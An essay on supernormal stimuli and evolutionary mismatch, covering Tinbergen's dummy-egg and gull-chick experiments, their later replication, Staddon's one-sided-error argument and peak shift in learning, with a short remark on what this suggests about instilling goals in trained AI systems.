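# Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch: did natural selection's proxies for fitness fail only in new conditions?

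## Drives, proxies and fitness: the question

Geese, gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will retrieve an egg that has rolled out of the nest. The bird stretches its neck over the egg and draws it back in with the underside of its bill. If an experimenter sets down a dummy egg larger than any the species lays, the bird will often roll that in too, and some birds, offered both, choose the dummy over their own egg. Ethologists, who study animal behaviour, call such a dummy a supernormal stimulus, meaning an artificial or exaggerated stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus the response evolved for.

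A bird that sits on a painted plaster egg gains nothing, and its own eggs may go cold. It is harder to settle when the fault arose. Perhaps it arose when the experimenter introduced the plaster egg. Until then, a large egg-shaped object beside the nest had nearly always been a real egg, so a bird that favoured large ones did well enough. Or perhaps the fault is far older. Natural selection produced a bird that responds to size and speckling, when it might have produced one that responds to its own offspring, and the experiment only revealed the difference.

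Biologists and psychologists give a similar explanation for why people overeat processed food or substitute pornography for partners. They call it evolutionary mismatch, in which a trait that aided reproduction in earlier conditions reduces it in present ones. The human cases are more contested than the egg, but they raise the same question of whether the proxies failed only when conditions changed.

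### Selection and inclusive fitness

Natural selection requires only that organisms reproduce, that their offspring inherit their features, that those features vary, and that some variants cause their bearers to leave more offspring than others do. A gull that leaves more chicks than its neighbours because lightning struck them was lucky, and selection has not favoured any of its features. Fitness is therefore a property of a type of organism, not a count of one animal's offspring. In *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, the anthropologist Donald Symons (1990) adopts the biologist Alan Grafen's definition of fitness as the number of offspring that a given design of animal will produce on average.

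An inherited feature can spread by leading an animal to help its relatives, as well as by increasing the number of its own offspring, because relatives share ancestors and so are more likely than strangers to carry the same feature. A bird that helps to rear its sister's chicks may raise fewer of its own, but the tendency to help can still become more common if the help adds enough to the sister's brood. Inclusive fitness is an organism's expected contribution of its genes to later generations, through both its own offspring and its effect on relatives.

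Selection sorts traits only by their effect on reproduction. In *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) show how narrow this criterion is by imagining what a different process might have made, such as wild horses with luggage racks, or bacteria that give their human hosts a jolt of caffeine before it is time to get up. Nobody has found anything of the kind in nature. Biologists find organs and behaviours that helped their bearers, or their bearers' kin, to reproduce, along with the by-products of these and some accidents.

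### Drives and the things they respond to

A drive is an evolved tendency to seek or respond to something, such as hunger or the urge to brood. Scott Alexander's essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* contrasts drives with an older, cruder arrangement, in which evolution inserted fixed behaviours, such as growing towards light. More complicated animals have drives and work out for themselves how to satisfy them. Evolution gave Alexander hunger, for example, and he worked out that he could open his fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese.

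A drive cannot respond to fitness itself, because fitness is a long-run consequence of an act and nobody can observe it at the time of acting (Tooby and Cosmides 1990, *The Past Explains the Present*). A goose with its bill over an egg can see an object's size, shape and pattern, but not the goose's future grandchildren. Symons argues similarly that, in shaping men's sexual attraction, selection could not have built a detector of a woman's age as such, only detectors of visible features that reliably went with age over a long stretch of the past. Such a feature is a proxy, something a drive responds to in place of fitness because the two went together in the past.

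Tooby and Cosmides use incest avoidance as a detailed example of a proxy. Mating with a close relative is risky because the offspring are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene and may be more open to disease. An animal cannot inspect another's genes, but in the small foraging groups of the human past, the children a person grew up with were usually siblings. The Westermarck mechanism, named after the anthropologist who proposed it, relies on this pattern. Close contact in the first years of life dampens later sexual interest. On Israeli kibbutzim, communal farms where unrelated children spent their early years together in small groups, the mechanism left those children with little sexual interest in one another. The logic would hold even if the kibbutz evidence proved weaker than Tooby and Cosmides took it to be, because growing up together is no longer a reliable sign of kinship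 when unrelated children are raised together.

### Ancestral conditions and distribution shift

Saying that a proxy worked "in the past" is imprecise, because the past included droughts and ice ages as well as ordinary years. The usual technical term is the environment of evolutionary adaptedness, which Tooby and Cosmides define as a statistical composite of the properties of past environments that mattered to a given adaptation, weighted by how often ancestors met them and how much they affected fitness. Readers often take the term to mean the African savannah or the Pleistocene, but Tooby and Cosmides don't mean a particular place or period. A plainer term is "ancestral conditions", meaning the range of situations, weighted by frequency, in which a given drive was selected. Effects on fitness still matter, because a rare situation that killed most of those who met it could shape a drive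 more than a common, harmless one.

Each drive therefore has its own ancestral conditions. Symons points out that two primate species may have evolved in the same trees and still have different ancestral conditions, because different features of the trees mattered to each. It also follows that recent history counts for little. Tooby and Cosmides compare the last 500 human generations, roughly the time since farming began, with the last 50,000, and conclude that the longer period matters a hundred times more. They allow exceptions where a single gene is enough to produce an adaptation, as in herding peoples whose adults can digest milk.

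Statisticians and machine-learning researchers would call what happened to the kibbutz children and the goose a distribution shift, a change in the situations a learner or organism meets compared with those that shaped it. Tooby and Cosmides call nearly the same thing an environmental "mutation", a change in some feature that had been stable for generations and that an inherited mechanism relied on. A single such change can be enough to make the mechanism fail.

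A change in the environment can also be irrelevant to a particular drive. Symons calls an environment novel when at least one feature to which the species is adapted lies outside its historic range. By that standard almost every living human is in a novel environment, even though gravity, temperature and conditions in the womb are much as they always were. Knowing that someone lives in a novel environment therefore tells us almost nothing about whether a given drive will misfire. For that we need to know which feature the drive responds to, and whether that feature still correlates with what it used to.

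### Carrying out adaptations, or aiming at fitness

An animal shaped by selection might pursue fitness itself, judging its circumstances and doing whatever will leave the most descendants. Or it might run inherited mechanisms that respond to cues, whether or not those responses still increase its fitness. Tooby and Cosmides take the second view in their 1992 chapter: "Individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers." Their example is a woman called Susan who salts her eggs. Someone who held the first view would ask how the salt increases Susan's fitness. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what taste for salt humans evolved, and how it matched the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene.

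Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, took up the phrase for readers interested in artificial intelligence. He uses the example of taste buds. Sugar and fat were once scarce and critical, so people who liked them ate better and had more children, and the preference spread. Ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything those ancestors ate, but taste buds have not changed. He compares this to a toaster, which does not redesign itself when somebody tries to push in a whole loaf. The toaster does not contain its designer's purpose, and natural selection had no designer at all, only a long history of some people having more children than others.

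The two pictures predict different things. In *Adaptation Executors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if taste aimed at fitness, people whose diets had too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Their tastes do not change this way. This is a better test than his claim that nobody who deliberately pursued genetic fitness would ever eat a cookie unless starving. That claim is too strong, because a cookie is an easy source of energy and refusing one may offend a useful friend.

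Some biologists and anthropologists did defend something like the first picture. Robin Dunbar, whom Symons quotes, suggested that the variety of social systems within a species comes from one underlying rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity", which produces different systems in different circumstances. Symons replies that this is like a chess program consisting only of the rule "win". Tooby and Cosmides argue more carefully that an all-purpose fitness-maximizer cannot exist. Any rule for acting has to rely on cues, and a cue is useful only if it occurs with some outcome more often than chance. But across all possible environments, any cue can occur with any outcome. Growing up together, for example, is a sign of kinship in a foraging band but not in a communal nursery. So no cue would be informative in a rule meant to work everywhere, and an animal that followed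 such a rule would act at random.

The argument is sound, but it does not rule out a creature that holds "leave more descendants" as one goal among others in a world it partly understands. A person who has read some genetics can adopt that goal. The more important point is that people almost never do. Symons notes that most people in industrial societies choose to reproduce far below their potential. Tooby and Cosmides add the case of the Hutterites, a North American religious community whose families averaged more than ten children. Other people saw how simple the method was and showed no inclination to copy it.

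The best evidence that human drives still promote fitness is the growth of the human population from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years, which would be surprising if people were bad at pursuing fitness. Tooby and Cosmides answer that better food production and medicine account for most and perhaps all of this growth, and that the population would still have grown even if most other human drives were misfiring. That seems right, so population growth can't show whether any single drive still promotes fitness.

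Symons also objects to calling maladaptive behaviour "off track". Neither the animal nor selection aims at fitness, he argues, so neither can stray from that aim. He is right about the psychology, and the goose has made no mistake by any standard of its own. We can still say that a drive misfires if we mean only that it lowers inclusive fitness in the case at hand. We can also say that selection "missed" fitness as a target if we mean only that selection sorted animals by fitness and the animals ended up pursuing other things.

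### Two diagnoses

One possible reason that animals evolved to pursue targets other than fitness is related to how complicated a target is. The standard measure of this is description length, the length of the shortest complete set of instructions that picks out the target and nothing else. "Leave as many copies of your genes as possible in later generations" is one line, and even a careful version with the arithmetic of kinship would fit on a page. A description of everything a particular person finds worth having in life would be much longer. It would include friendship, but perhaps not with a flatterer, some music, and comfort, though not comfort gained by cheating a brother. Each entry needs qualifying, and no entry lets you work out the next. Description length does depend on the vocabulary available, since a biologist has a single word for genes and a goose has none.

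The first diagnosis is that selection missed its target because of a generalization problem, in which the cases it acted on did not separate that target from rival targets. Two targets are coextensive if they agree in every situation met so far. Suppose that "roll in large speckled egg-shaped things" and "roll in your own eggs" were coextensive for a goose's ancestors. Birds with either tendency would then have left equally many descendants, so selection could not have favored one over the other. If this is what happened, the drives should have tracked fitness closely in ancestral conditions, though not necessarily perfectly. A proxy is effectively exact if its misfires in those conditions reduced fitness too little for selection to remove them. Serious misfires should begin when some input moves outside its old range, and they should involve the feature that moved. A species that keeps meeting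 cases that separate the proxy from the target, and loses appreciable fitness in them, should in time evolve a better proxy.

The second diagnosis is that the target is too complex. Specifying it takes so much information that selection would have missed it even with plenty of cases that distinguished it from its rivals. On this view, errors that reduce fitness should also appear in ancestral conditions. Environmental change might make them worse but would not cause them. Selection should hit simple targets more often than complex ones, and each additional case should correct only a little of the error.

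Animals do not pursue inclusive fitness, although it can be stated briefly. Some writers infer from its brevity that the failure must have been one of generalization rather than specification, but there may be other explanations. If animals cannot observe fitness when they act, as Tooby and Cosmides hold, they might need proxies even in a world that never changed.

The question matters outside biology because people who argue about artificial intelligence use this case as evidence of how hard it is to train a goal into a system. Engineers adjust an AI system over many rounds according to how it scores on a set of cases, much as selection sorted animals by their descendants, and in neither process does anyone write the resulting tendencies by hand. If selection failed because its goal was too complex, engineers who pick a simple goal should have a fair chance of instilling it, and the concern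 would be complex goals, such as the full list of what people value. If the trouble was generalization to new conditions, picking a simple goal gives them little protection. They would need training cases in which pursuing the goal and pursuing its likely proxies lead to different behavior, and, unlike selection, they can look for such cases in advance.

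## Tinbergen's dummies: what counts as a supernormal stimulus

In the 1930s, ethologists began offering animals dummy eggs, fish and beaks, and the idea that natural selection's proxies fail on new inputs still relies heavily on their findings. The best known, the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen, coined the term "supernormal stimulus" and shared the 1973 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. Some of the experiments are solid, but others are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. One famous result reached the textbooks only after Tinbergen had adjusted his data.

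The psychologist Deirdre Barrett (2016), in *Supernormal Stimuli*, uses the term in its usual sense, which depends on a comparison with the stimulus for which the instinct evolved. Without testing that natural stimulus, an experimenter may learn a lot about the animal but can't show that any other stimulus is supernormal.

### Sign stimuli and the familiar

Most of the early experiments with dummies tested only which features of an object an animal responds to at all. Tinbergen (1948) argued in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* that inborn behaviour is always a response to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. The animal ignores the rest, even when its senses can register it.

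Tinbergen's main example was the three-spined stickleback, a small fish whose males turn red underneath in spring, build a nest and defend the water around it. He and his student Joost ter Pelkwijk lowered models into more than 20 occupied territories. The males attacked models with red bellies much more intensely than silver ones, and it made almost no difference how accurately the models were shaped. Models with a red back were far less effective at provoking attacks than models with a red belly, so the sign stimulus is red on the belly, not just the color red.

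These results show that a crude model can work, but not that it works better than a real rival. The English ornithologist David Lack found that territorial robins attacked a tuft of red breast feathers and ignored a complete stuffed robin, but the stuffed robin was a young bird with a spotted brown breast. The tuft was not compared with a red-breasted adult, a robin's natural opponent, so the result does not show that the tuft was a supernormal stimulus.

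Sign stimuli can also compensate for one another. Male grayling butterflies chase passing females and will chase paper models too, most readily if the model is dark, close and fluttering. Tinbergen and his co-workers found that a white model that glided past became more attractive if they either painted it dark or made it flutter, and the two changes worked about equally well. Tinbergen called this the rule of heterogeneous summation. It helps to explain how birds could prefer a painted lump of plaster to a real egg, since an extreme value of one feature can make up for deficiencies in several others.

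A preference for the familiar is a separate effect, and it should usually work against dummies. Noble and Lehrman, in *Egg Recognition by the Laughing Gull*, describe choice tests in a New Jersey colony of over 500 birds in 1938. They replaced a gull's nest with two identical artificial nests, side by side, and put a different clutch in each. After the bird had chosen, they swapped the clutches and let it choose again, which revealed any bird that simply favoured one side. The gulls chose normal eggs over plaster eggs that matched them in size and roughly in weight and were painted to look as real as possible (six tests). They also chose normal eggs over real ones with blue spots (six tests), red spots (four) or yellow spots (two), and over the eggs of another species, the clapper rail (two).

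Some of the normal clutches came from other nests, so the gulls were not just choosing their own eggs. In four tests that paired their own eggs with lighter gull eggs, the birds hesitated, settled on the lighter ones and rolled their own in beside them. Noble and Lehrman could not say how much of this was inborn, since wild adults may have sat on eggs before, and they pointed out that all the earlier work on wild birds had the same problem. This doubt also applies to tests with giant eggs. Familiarity alone can't explain why some birds accept an egg larger than any they have seen. But experience might have taught them that eggs are large and speckled, and the dummy might then exceed a standard that they had partly learned.

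### Larger and brighter eggs

In 1937, the German zoologist Otto Koehler and his co-worker A. Zagarus reported one of the earliest well-known egg-choice experiments. They found that ringed plovers, small shorebirds that lay light brown eggs with darker brown spots, preferred a white egg with black spots, whose markings stood out much more sharply than those on their own eggs.

Tinbergen reported the most famous case, the oystercatcher, in his 1951 book *The Study of Instinct*. He offered the birds an egg of normal oystercatcher size, one the size of a herring gull's egg, and a dummy twice as long as the herring gull's. They usually chose the largest, although an oystercatcher can hardly sit on an egg that size. They also preferred a clutch of five eggs to their usual three.

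Gerard Baerends, a former student of Tinbergen's, spent much of the following decades studying what a herring gull looks for in an egg, later working with Rudolf Drent. According to the University of Groningen, Baerends decorated about two hundred dummy eggs and took them with his students to a colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling, where he tested flat, square and giant eggs as well as normally shaped ones.

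Egg-rolling is awkward to measure because it depends on more than the egg. Noble and Lehrman's gulls would usually roll eggs in from a foot away if the nest was empty. If the nest already held eggs, they ignored any that lay more than two or three inches from the edge. A fair comparison has to hold such things constant, so Baerends and Drent placed two dummies next to each other on the rim of the nest and recorded which one the returning gull rolled in first.

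Individual gulls tended to take the egg from one side of the nest whatever the eggs were like, which could spoil the results. Baerends and Drent used this habit to measure the birds' preferences. Suppose a gull favours the left. The experimenter puts a standard dummy on the left and a slightly larger one on the right, then enlarges the right-hand dummy until the gull switches sides. The size difference at that point measures the strength of the side preference. The experimenter can then replace one of the standard dummies with, say, a green one, and find out how large a dummy of the standard colour must be to match it. This puts size, colour and speckling on a single scale, with the size of a standard egg as the unit.

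Herring gulls preferred larger dummy eggs to smaller ones, even well beyond the size of any egg they lay. They also preferred green to the natural brown and speckled eggs to plain ones, and stronger contrast between speckles and background made an egg more attractive. These effects roughly added together, as expected from the rule of heterogeneous summation, so the most effective egg was unlike any that herring gulls lay. Size matters a great deal, but the University of Groningen's popular summary is too strong in claiming that gulls respond only to size and shape and hardly care about spots or colour. Baerends and Drent could detect the smaller effects of colour and speckling because they measured them against size.

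Many people know the giant egg from a different story, in which Tinbergen offers a goose its own egg and a volleyball and the goose picks the volleyball. The usual version leaves out how many geese were tested and how often they chose. The research behind it is a 1938 paper on greylag geese by Tinbergen and the Austrian ethologist Konrad Lorenz. They studied how much of the retrieving movement is a fixed pattern and how much the goose steers as it goes. In 1948 Tinbergen cited the paper for a weaker claim, that gulls and many other ground-nesting birds will try to incubate all sorts of rounded objects, whose size and colour can vary within very wide limits. A goose that tries to retrieve a ball shows that it accepts balls, but only a choice test can show whether it prefers them to eggs. The oystercatchers and herring gulls are much better evidence of preference.

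### Butterflies and courting fish

Butterflies provide another case. In 1958 Dietrich Magnus published a study of the silver-washed fritillary, an orange woodland butterfly whose males pursue females in flight. A flying female's wings flash their orange upper sides about ten times a second. Magnus built a rotating apparatus that let him vary the colour, size and flashing speed separately. The males preferred flashing much faster than any female could manage, up to about 140 flashes a second, which is near the limit of what their eyes can distinguish from steady colour. They also preferred dummies larger than a real female.

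William Rowland's experiment with female sticklebacks is smaller but more precise. He showed each female two dummy males at once, on a carousel that moved them roughly as a male circles during courtship. The larger dummy was 25 per cent longer than the largest male in the females' population. Rowland measured how much each female followed each dummy, which is what a willing female does with a real male.

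The females followed the larger dummy more but still followed the smaller one. They divided their following roughly in proportion to the areas of the two silhouettes, so a dummy with twice the area of the other would get about two thirds of the following. Females that followed a lot and females that followed little split their attention in the same way. This suggests a rule that would work well among real males and that females still apply when an experimenter presents a dummy larger than any real male could be.

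### The gull chick and the red patch

Herring gulls have a yellow bill with a red patch near the tip of the lower half. Newly hatched chicks peck at the patch, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1937 Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one with its natural colours and one with the red patch painted over in yellow. Two chicks that he had taken from the nest soon after hatching pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head. Two chicks from an incubator, which had never seen a parent, showed the same preference.

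Tinbergen thought Goethe had established the patch's effect beyond doubt, but that someone should try other colours. He and his students did so using cardboard heads with yellow bills and patches that varied in colour or position. The experiment became one of the most widely taught in biology, usually as proof that chicks prefer red to every other colour.

Tinbergen's original data, published in April 1948 in the Dutch natural history magazine *De Levende Natuur*, showed that chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one. He later blamed his method, because he had shown the chicks the red-patched head more often than any other. A chick may lose interest in a head it sees repeatedly, which would have lowered the score for red, so Tinbergen adjusted his figures. Later still, he described the experiment as though he had shown every head equally often, which he had not.

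The story changed a little with each telling. In "Zilvermeeuwennieuws" ("Herring gull news"), a 1955 article in the same magazine, Tinbergen referred readers to his April 1948 piece and wrote that model tests had shown that newly hatched chicks peck at all red objects when begging. This doesn't strictly contradict the earlier data, since chicks do peck at red things, and Goethe had seen them try cherries and the soles of rubber shoes. But a reader of the 1955 article would not know that black had ranked first in those data.

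These discrepancies came to light because Tinbergen left some papers and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that ten Cate became interested in the old data sheets and noticed that they did not match the published accounts. Some students on his course then suggested repeating the experiment.

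In *Tinbergen revisited*, ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) describe repeating Tinbergen's experiment twice. The first time, they used replicas of the original heads and, like Tinbergen, showed the red-patched one more often than the rest. Red again failed to come first. The second time, they showed all the heads equally often, as Tinbergen claimed to have done. Red came first, and the other heads stayed in the same order. The comparison also confirmed Tinbergen's explanation, because the chicks' interest in the red-patched head dropped disproportionately when they saw it more often.

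Tinbergen was right about the chicks and about why his experiment had gone wrong, but what he did was still not good practice. He corrected a result in the direction he expected, then described a test he had never run. If he had been wrong, readers of his later books could not have found out. In a separate essay on the affair, ten Cate discusses expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to see what they expect, as one possible reason. Acronym Required's *Gulled?* (2009), a blog post about that essay, raises the possibility that the affair might be no more than an interesting footnote, since the repeat found that chicks do peck more at red. But the repeat found this only in its second experiment, and the one Tinbergen actually carried out was the first.

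Red is the natural colour of the patch, so even a clear preference for red would show only that red is a sign stimulus. If chicks had really preferred a black patch, it would have been a supernormal stimulus, because they would have chosen it over the natural one. Tinbergen's raw data therefore contained a better candidate for a supernormal stimulus than his corrected data did, but the replication removes that candidate.

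The case for a supernormal bill comes from a different model, a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported in 1950 that this rod drew more pecks than a realistic three-dimensional model of a gull's head. The rod is long and narrow and has sharply contrasting marks, and each of these features had increased pecking in other tests. Popular accounts often reverse the colours. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran, for example, described a stick with three red stripes. The replication by ten Cate and colleagues tested patches on bills but not the rod, so it does not affect that result.

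### Some awkward cases for the definition

A dummy twice the size of anything in nature is clearly "stronger than the natural stimulus", but the phrase is less clear when natural stimuli vary. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot*, a study in which researchers moved chicks between nests, found that a larger red spot increased pecking. But spots vary in size from parent to parent, and a chick whose mother has a large one is responding to an ordinary gull. If "natural" meant "average", about half of all parents would count as supernormal. It makes more sense to compare the dummy with the whole range that the animal's ancestors commonly met, so it was useful that Rowland measured his dummy against the largest male in the population.

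That study also found that chicks that had grown up with a large-spotted mother pecked more intensely, which suggests that experience had altered the response. A stimulus can therefore be supernormal even if the preference for it is partly learned, as long as the response itself evolved and the stimulus lies outside the range for which it evolved.

Adult Arctic terns have plain red bills in the breeding season, so these are the bills a hungry chick sees. *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura* reports that chicks pecked more at a bill with a black tip, which adults have in winter, than at a plain red one. On Barrett's definition the black-tipped bill should count as supernormal, because the pecking response evolved to deal with a parent in summer. A supernormal stimulus therefore need not be artificial, although artificial ones are the easiest to recognise. It can be common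 in the animal's world and still occur outside the conditions in which a particular response was useful, which agrees with Symons's point that each adaptation has its own ancestral conditions.

### What a choice test can show

If a gull repeatedly rolls in the larger of two dummy eggs, even after the experimenter swaps their positions, it has a real preference for the larger one. That preference applies to a single response in a single situation, and the rest of the gull's behaviour may depend on other things.

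Tinbergen pointed out that much inborn behaviour is a chain in which each step has its own sign stimuli, so an animal's first response to a dummy may not predict its later ones. The digger wasp he studied hunts honeybees and will hover beside a stick or stone on a moving thread, but it pounces only if the object also smells of bee. Someone who recorded only the hovering might conclude that the wasp can't tell bees from sticks. A bird's response to eggs may also have steps, since it chooses an egg by sight but then has to sit on it. One of Noble and Lehrman's gulls left its own species' eggs, which lay in a flattened nest, to try some clapper rail eggs in a deep one. It sat there for three minutes, stood up and went back. A bird might also choose a giant egg and later leave it, and a test that ends with the first choice would not show this.

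The gap between preference and fitness is wider still. The expected cost of a misfire is roughly the chance that the animal meets the misleading stimulus, multiplied by the number of surviving offspring it loses each time it does. A choice test fixes the first quantity by hand, because the experimenter makes sure that the bird meets a dummy. It usually doesn't measure the second at all. Nobody needs to doubt that an oystercatcher which sat on a giant dummy for the whole season would lose its brood. But if oystercatchers never met giant eggs before Tinbergen arrived, the preference had cost them nothing, however strong it was. (Cuckoos, which put eggs in other birds' nests, are a different matter.)

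Other experiments measure losses. Black-headed gulls carry away the empty shell soon after a chick hatches, and Tinbergen (1960), in *Eidoppen zijn gevaarlijk* ("Eggshells are dangerous"), describes how he and his colleagues tested whether this helps. Crows and herring gulls took more of the eggs that had an empty shell beside them than of those that did not. Counting these losses comes close to measuring fitness, because it concerns whether the young survive.

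*Families on the spot* (2009) reports that when researchers enlarged the red spot on the bill of one bird in pairs of wild yellow-legged gulls, the bird's partner doubled its feeding effort. The chicks may have gained from the extra food, and the partner may have had a worse season the following year as a result of the extra work. Feeding effort alone doesn't show which effect was larger.

Koehler and Zagarus's plovers liked white eggs best. Tinbergen, Broekhuysen and colleagues (1962), in *Egg Shell Removal By the Black-Headed Gull, Larus Ridibundus L*, found that carrion crows and herring gulls discover white eggs more readily than normal gull eggs. If the same is true on a plover's beach, the eggs the plovers preferred would be among the first that predators took. But a plover doesn't choose the colour of the eggs it lays, so its preference doesn't affect its brood until someone puts a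 white egg in front of it.

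## Why a selected response can be strongest outside its natural range

Tinbergen's oystercatchers usually chose an egg twice as long as a herring gull's. No oystercatcher had met an egg that size before, so selection cannot have favoured birds for preferring one. So many animals respond in a similar way, and to so many kinds of stimulus, that researchers have looked for a general reason why a response should be strongest outside the range in which selection shaped it.

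### Errors on one side only

The psychologist John Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, argued that selection penalizes errors only on the side of the natural range where they occur. Suppose that a species' eggs vary a little around size 10, and that the ground near its nests is littered with smaller roundish things such as pebbles, snail shells and stunted eggs that will never hatch. A bird wastes effort and crowds its nest if it rolls in pebbles, and loses chicks if it ignores real eggs, so selection will favour a response that is weak at pebble size and strong at egg size.

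Birds almost never met egg-like objects of size 20, which is larger than any real egg. Sitting on one would have been ruinous, but such encounters were too rare for a wrong response to have much effect on how many descendants birds left. A bird that refused everything above size 12 would have left about as many as a bird that responded more strongly the larger the object. Selection therefore constrains the response to objects smaller than eggs but not to larger ones. If whatever makes the response increase from pebbles to eggs continues beyond that range, the response will keep increasing past the largest egg.

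Macmillan's biology textbook briefly applies this reasoning to the goose that retrieves a football. Selection probably favoured geese that responded to large eggs outside the nest, but eggs never reach the size of footballs, so selection never shaped a sensible response to one. The football is weak evidence of a preference, but the reasoning does not depend on this example.

A supernormal preference may arise even if choosing too large a stimulus does some harm. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions*, a study of a small African fish that lives in empty snail shells, suggests that this may happen when, in realistic conditions, the benefit of preferring slightly exaggerated stimuli outweighs the harm of choosing ones that are too exaggerated. The researchers offered the fish printed replicas of shells, and most often the fish's preference was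 still rising at the most extreme replica. That replica's features were three standard deviations above the population average, which is still possible in nature, so the result does not yet show a supernormal preference. But these fish had no preferred size within the range they might meet. Shells as large as the most extreme replica are so rare that the fish would seldom get to act on the preference.

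Staddon's argument also implies that the effect should often be absent. If objects that are too large are as common and as harmful to respond to as objects that are too small, selection acts equally against both errors and the response should peak in the middle. The effect should also be absent if the only things a bird could mistake for an egg are very unlike one, because the response will already have fallen to nothing before it reaches them, leaving no errors for selection to correct. The direction of the effect should depend on which errors were common, so a bird whose ancestors were surrounded by oversized false eggs should prefer eggs that are a little too small.

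This argument explains why selection would not remove a preference for giant eggs, but not why the preference exists. If selection has not shaped the response to eggs beyond the natural size range, that response could just as well weaken or level off. To explain the preference, we need to know how animals in general respond to things they have never encountered. Psychologists have studied this with far more control over an animal's past than anyone has over a gull's ancestry.

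### Peak shift

If a pigeon has learned to peck at a green light for food, it will also peck at lights of slightly different colours, though less as the difference grows. Psychologists call this generalization, and a graph of the response against the colour is usually a bell-shaped curve centred on the light that brought food. The width of the curve depends on experience. Wisniewski, Church and Mercado (2009), in *Learning-related shifts in generalization gradients for complex sounds*, cite a 1960 experiment in which pigeons learned to respond to a tone and their curves narrowed with further training.

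The American psychologist Kenneth Spence proposed in 1937 that an animal that has learned to accept one stimulus and reject another has two tendencies. The tendency to respond is strongest at the accepted stimulus, and the tendency to hold back is strongest at the rejected one. The animal's response depends on the difference between the two. If they overlap, that difference can be greatest at a stimulus other than the accepted one.

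H. M. Hanson tested this on pigeons in a study published in 1959. His birds got food for pecking at a green light with a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and no food for pecking at a second light. When he then tried a range of colours, they pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550, away from the unrewarded light. The effect was greatest in the birds whose unrewarded light was 555 nanometres, the closest to the rewarded one. In this effect, called peak shift, an animal trained to accept one stimulus and reject another responds most to a third that is further from the rejected one.

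Suppose a bird's tendency to accept an egg follows a bell curve centred on size 10, with a height of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Its tendency to reject the egg follows a bell curve with the same standard deviation, but centred on size 8 and with a height of 0.5. Acceptance at size x is then exp(−(x − 10)²/8), rejection is 0.5 × exp(−(x − 8)²/8), and the response is acceptance minus rejection.

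| Egg size | Acceptance | Rejection | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 11 | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

The response peaks at about 0.74 near size 10.6, compared with 0.70 at size 10 (the table rounds each figure separately). Around size 10, the acceptance curve is flat at its top while the rejection curve is still falling steeply, so a slightly larger egg, being further from size 8, reduces rejection more than it reduces acceptance. Every egg between 10 and roughly 11.2 draws a stronger response than an egg of size 10.

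Changing the numbers shows when the effect appears. Raising the height of the rejection curve to 0.8 moves the peak out to about 10.9. If the rejected size is 4, far from 10, the peak is at about 10.03, a shift too small to notice. If the bird also rejects size 12 as strongly as size 8, the two rejection curves shift the peak equally in opposite directions, so it returns to exactly 10, although the response there drops to 0.39. Staddon's argument also leads us to expect no supernormal effect in these last two cases.

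Experimental results match the example on this point. *When time matters*, a study of conditioning, placed an unrewarded stimulus on each side of the rewarded one and found no shift, as predicted. It cites an earlier experiment on people with the same result. An animal that learns to tell a stimulus from its absence also shows no shift. Pigeons that got food for responding to a 1,000-hertz tone, and none during silence, responded most to tones of about 1,000 hertz.

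The theory also predicts that a bird will respond even less to stimuli beyond the rejected one than to the rejected one itself. In the egg example, the response is lowest near size 6, although the rejected size is 8. This is hard to see in practice because a pigeon that never pecks at the rejected stimulus cannot peck any less at another. In 1965 Norman Guttman got round the problem by first rewarding six pigeons for pecking at 19 different colours, so that they pecked readily at all of them, and only then training them to tell 550 from 560 nanometres. The birds pecked least at colours on the far side of the unrewarded one, as the theory predicts.

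Subtracting one bell curve from another cannot fully explain these responses, however, because it can only lower them. In the example, the best egg scores 0.74, whereas an egg of size 10 would have scored 1 without any rejection. Hanson's pigeons instead pecked faster at the peak than birds with no discrimination training did at their rewarded light. *Developmental Designs and Adult Functions of Cortical Maps in Multiple Modalities* describes this increase, known as behavioural contrast, as regularly accompanying peak shift. In *Olfactory experience shapes the evaluation of odour similarity in ants*, researchers fitted the two curves to the behaviour of ants that had learned to prefer one smell to another, and adding the curves accounted for only part of that behaviour.

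Human data need extra care because people form rules they can put into words, which ants and pigeons presumably don't. Someone who has learned to pick the greener of two patches may conclude "the greener the better" and favour the greenest patch available, while another person sticks to patches that resemble the rewarded one. The average of their responses may peak slightly beyond the rewarded patch even if neither person's own curve does. Livesey and McLaren (2009) found that people's response curves had a shifted peak early in the test but later became a steady rise. They attribute this to a change from judging by similarity to following a rule.

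### Curves that keep rising

The larger difficulty for the egg example is that peak shift between two bell curves explains only a preference for slightly oversized eggs, and some eggs of size 10.6 probably exist in nature anyway. Oystercatchers and herring gulls preferred much larger eggs. At size 20 the response is less than one hundred-thousandth of its peak, so a bird built this way would ignore a giant dummy egg.

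In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, the ethologists Stefano Ghirlanda and Enquist trace the difference to the sense organs. They describe a stimulus by how strongly it activates each receptor cell, on a scale from 0 to 1. To calculate the overlap between two stimuli, they multiply the two numbers for each cell and add up the products. An animal should respond more strongly the more a stimulus overlaps with what the animal accepts and the less it overlaps with what the animal rejects.

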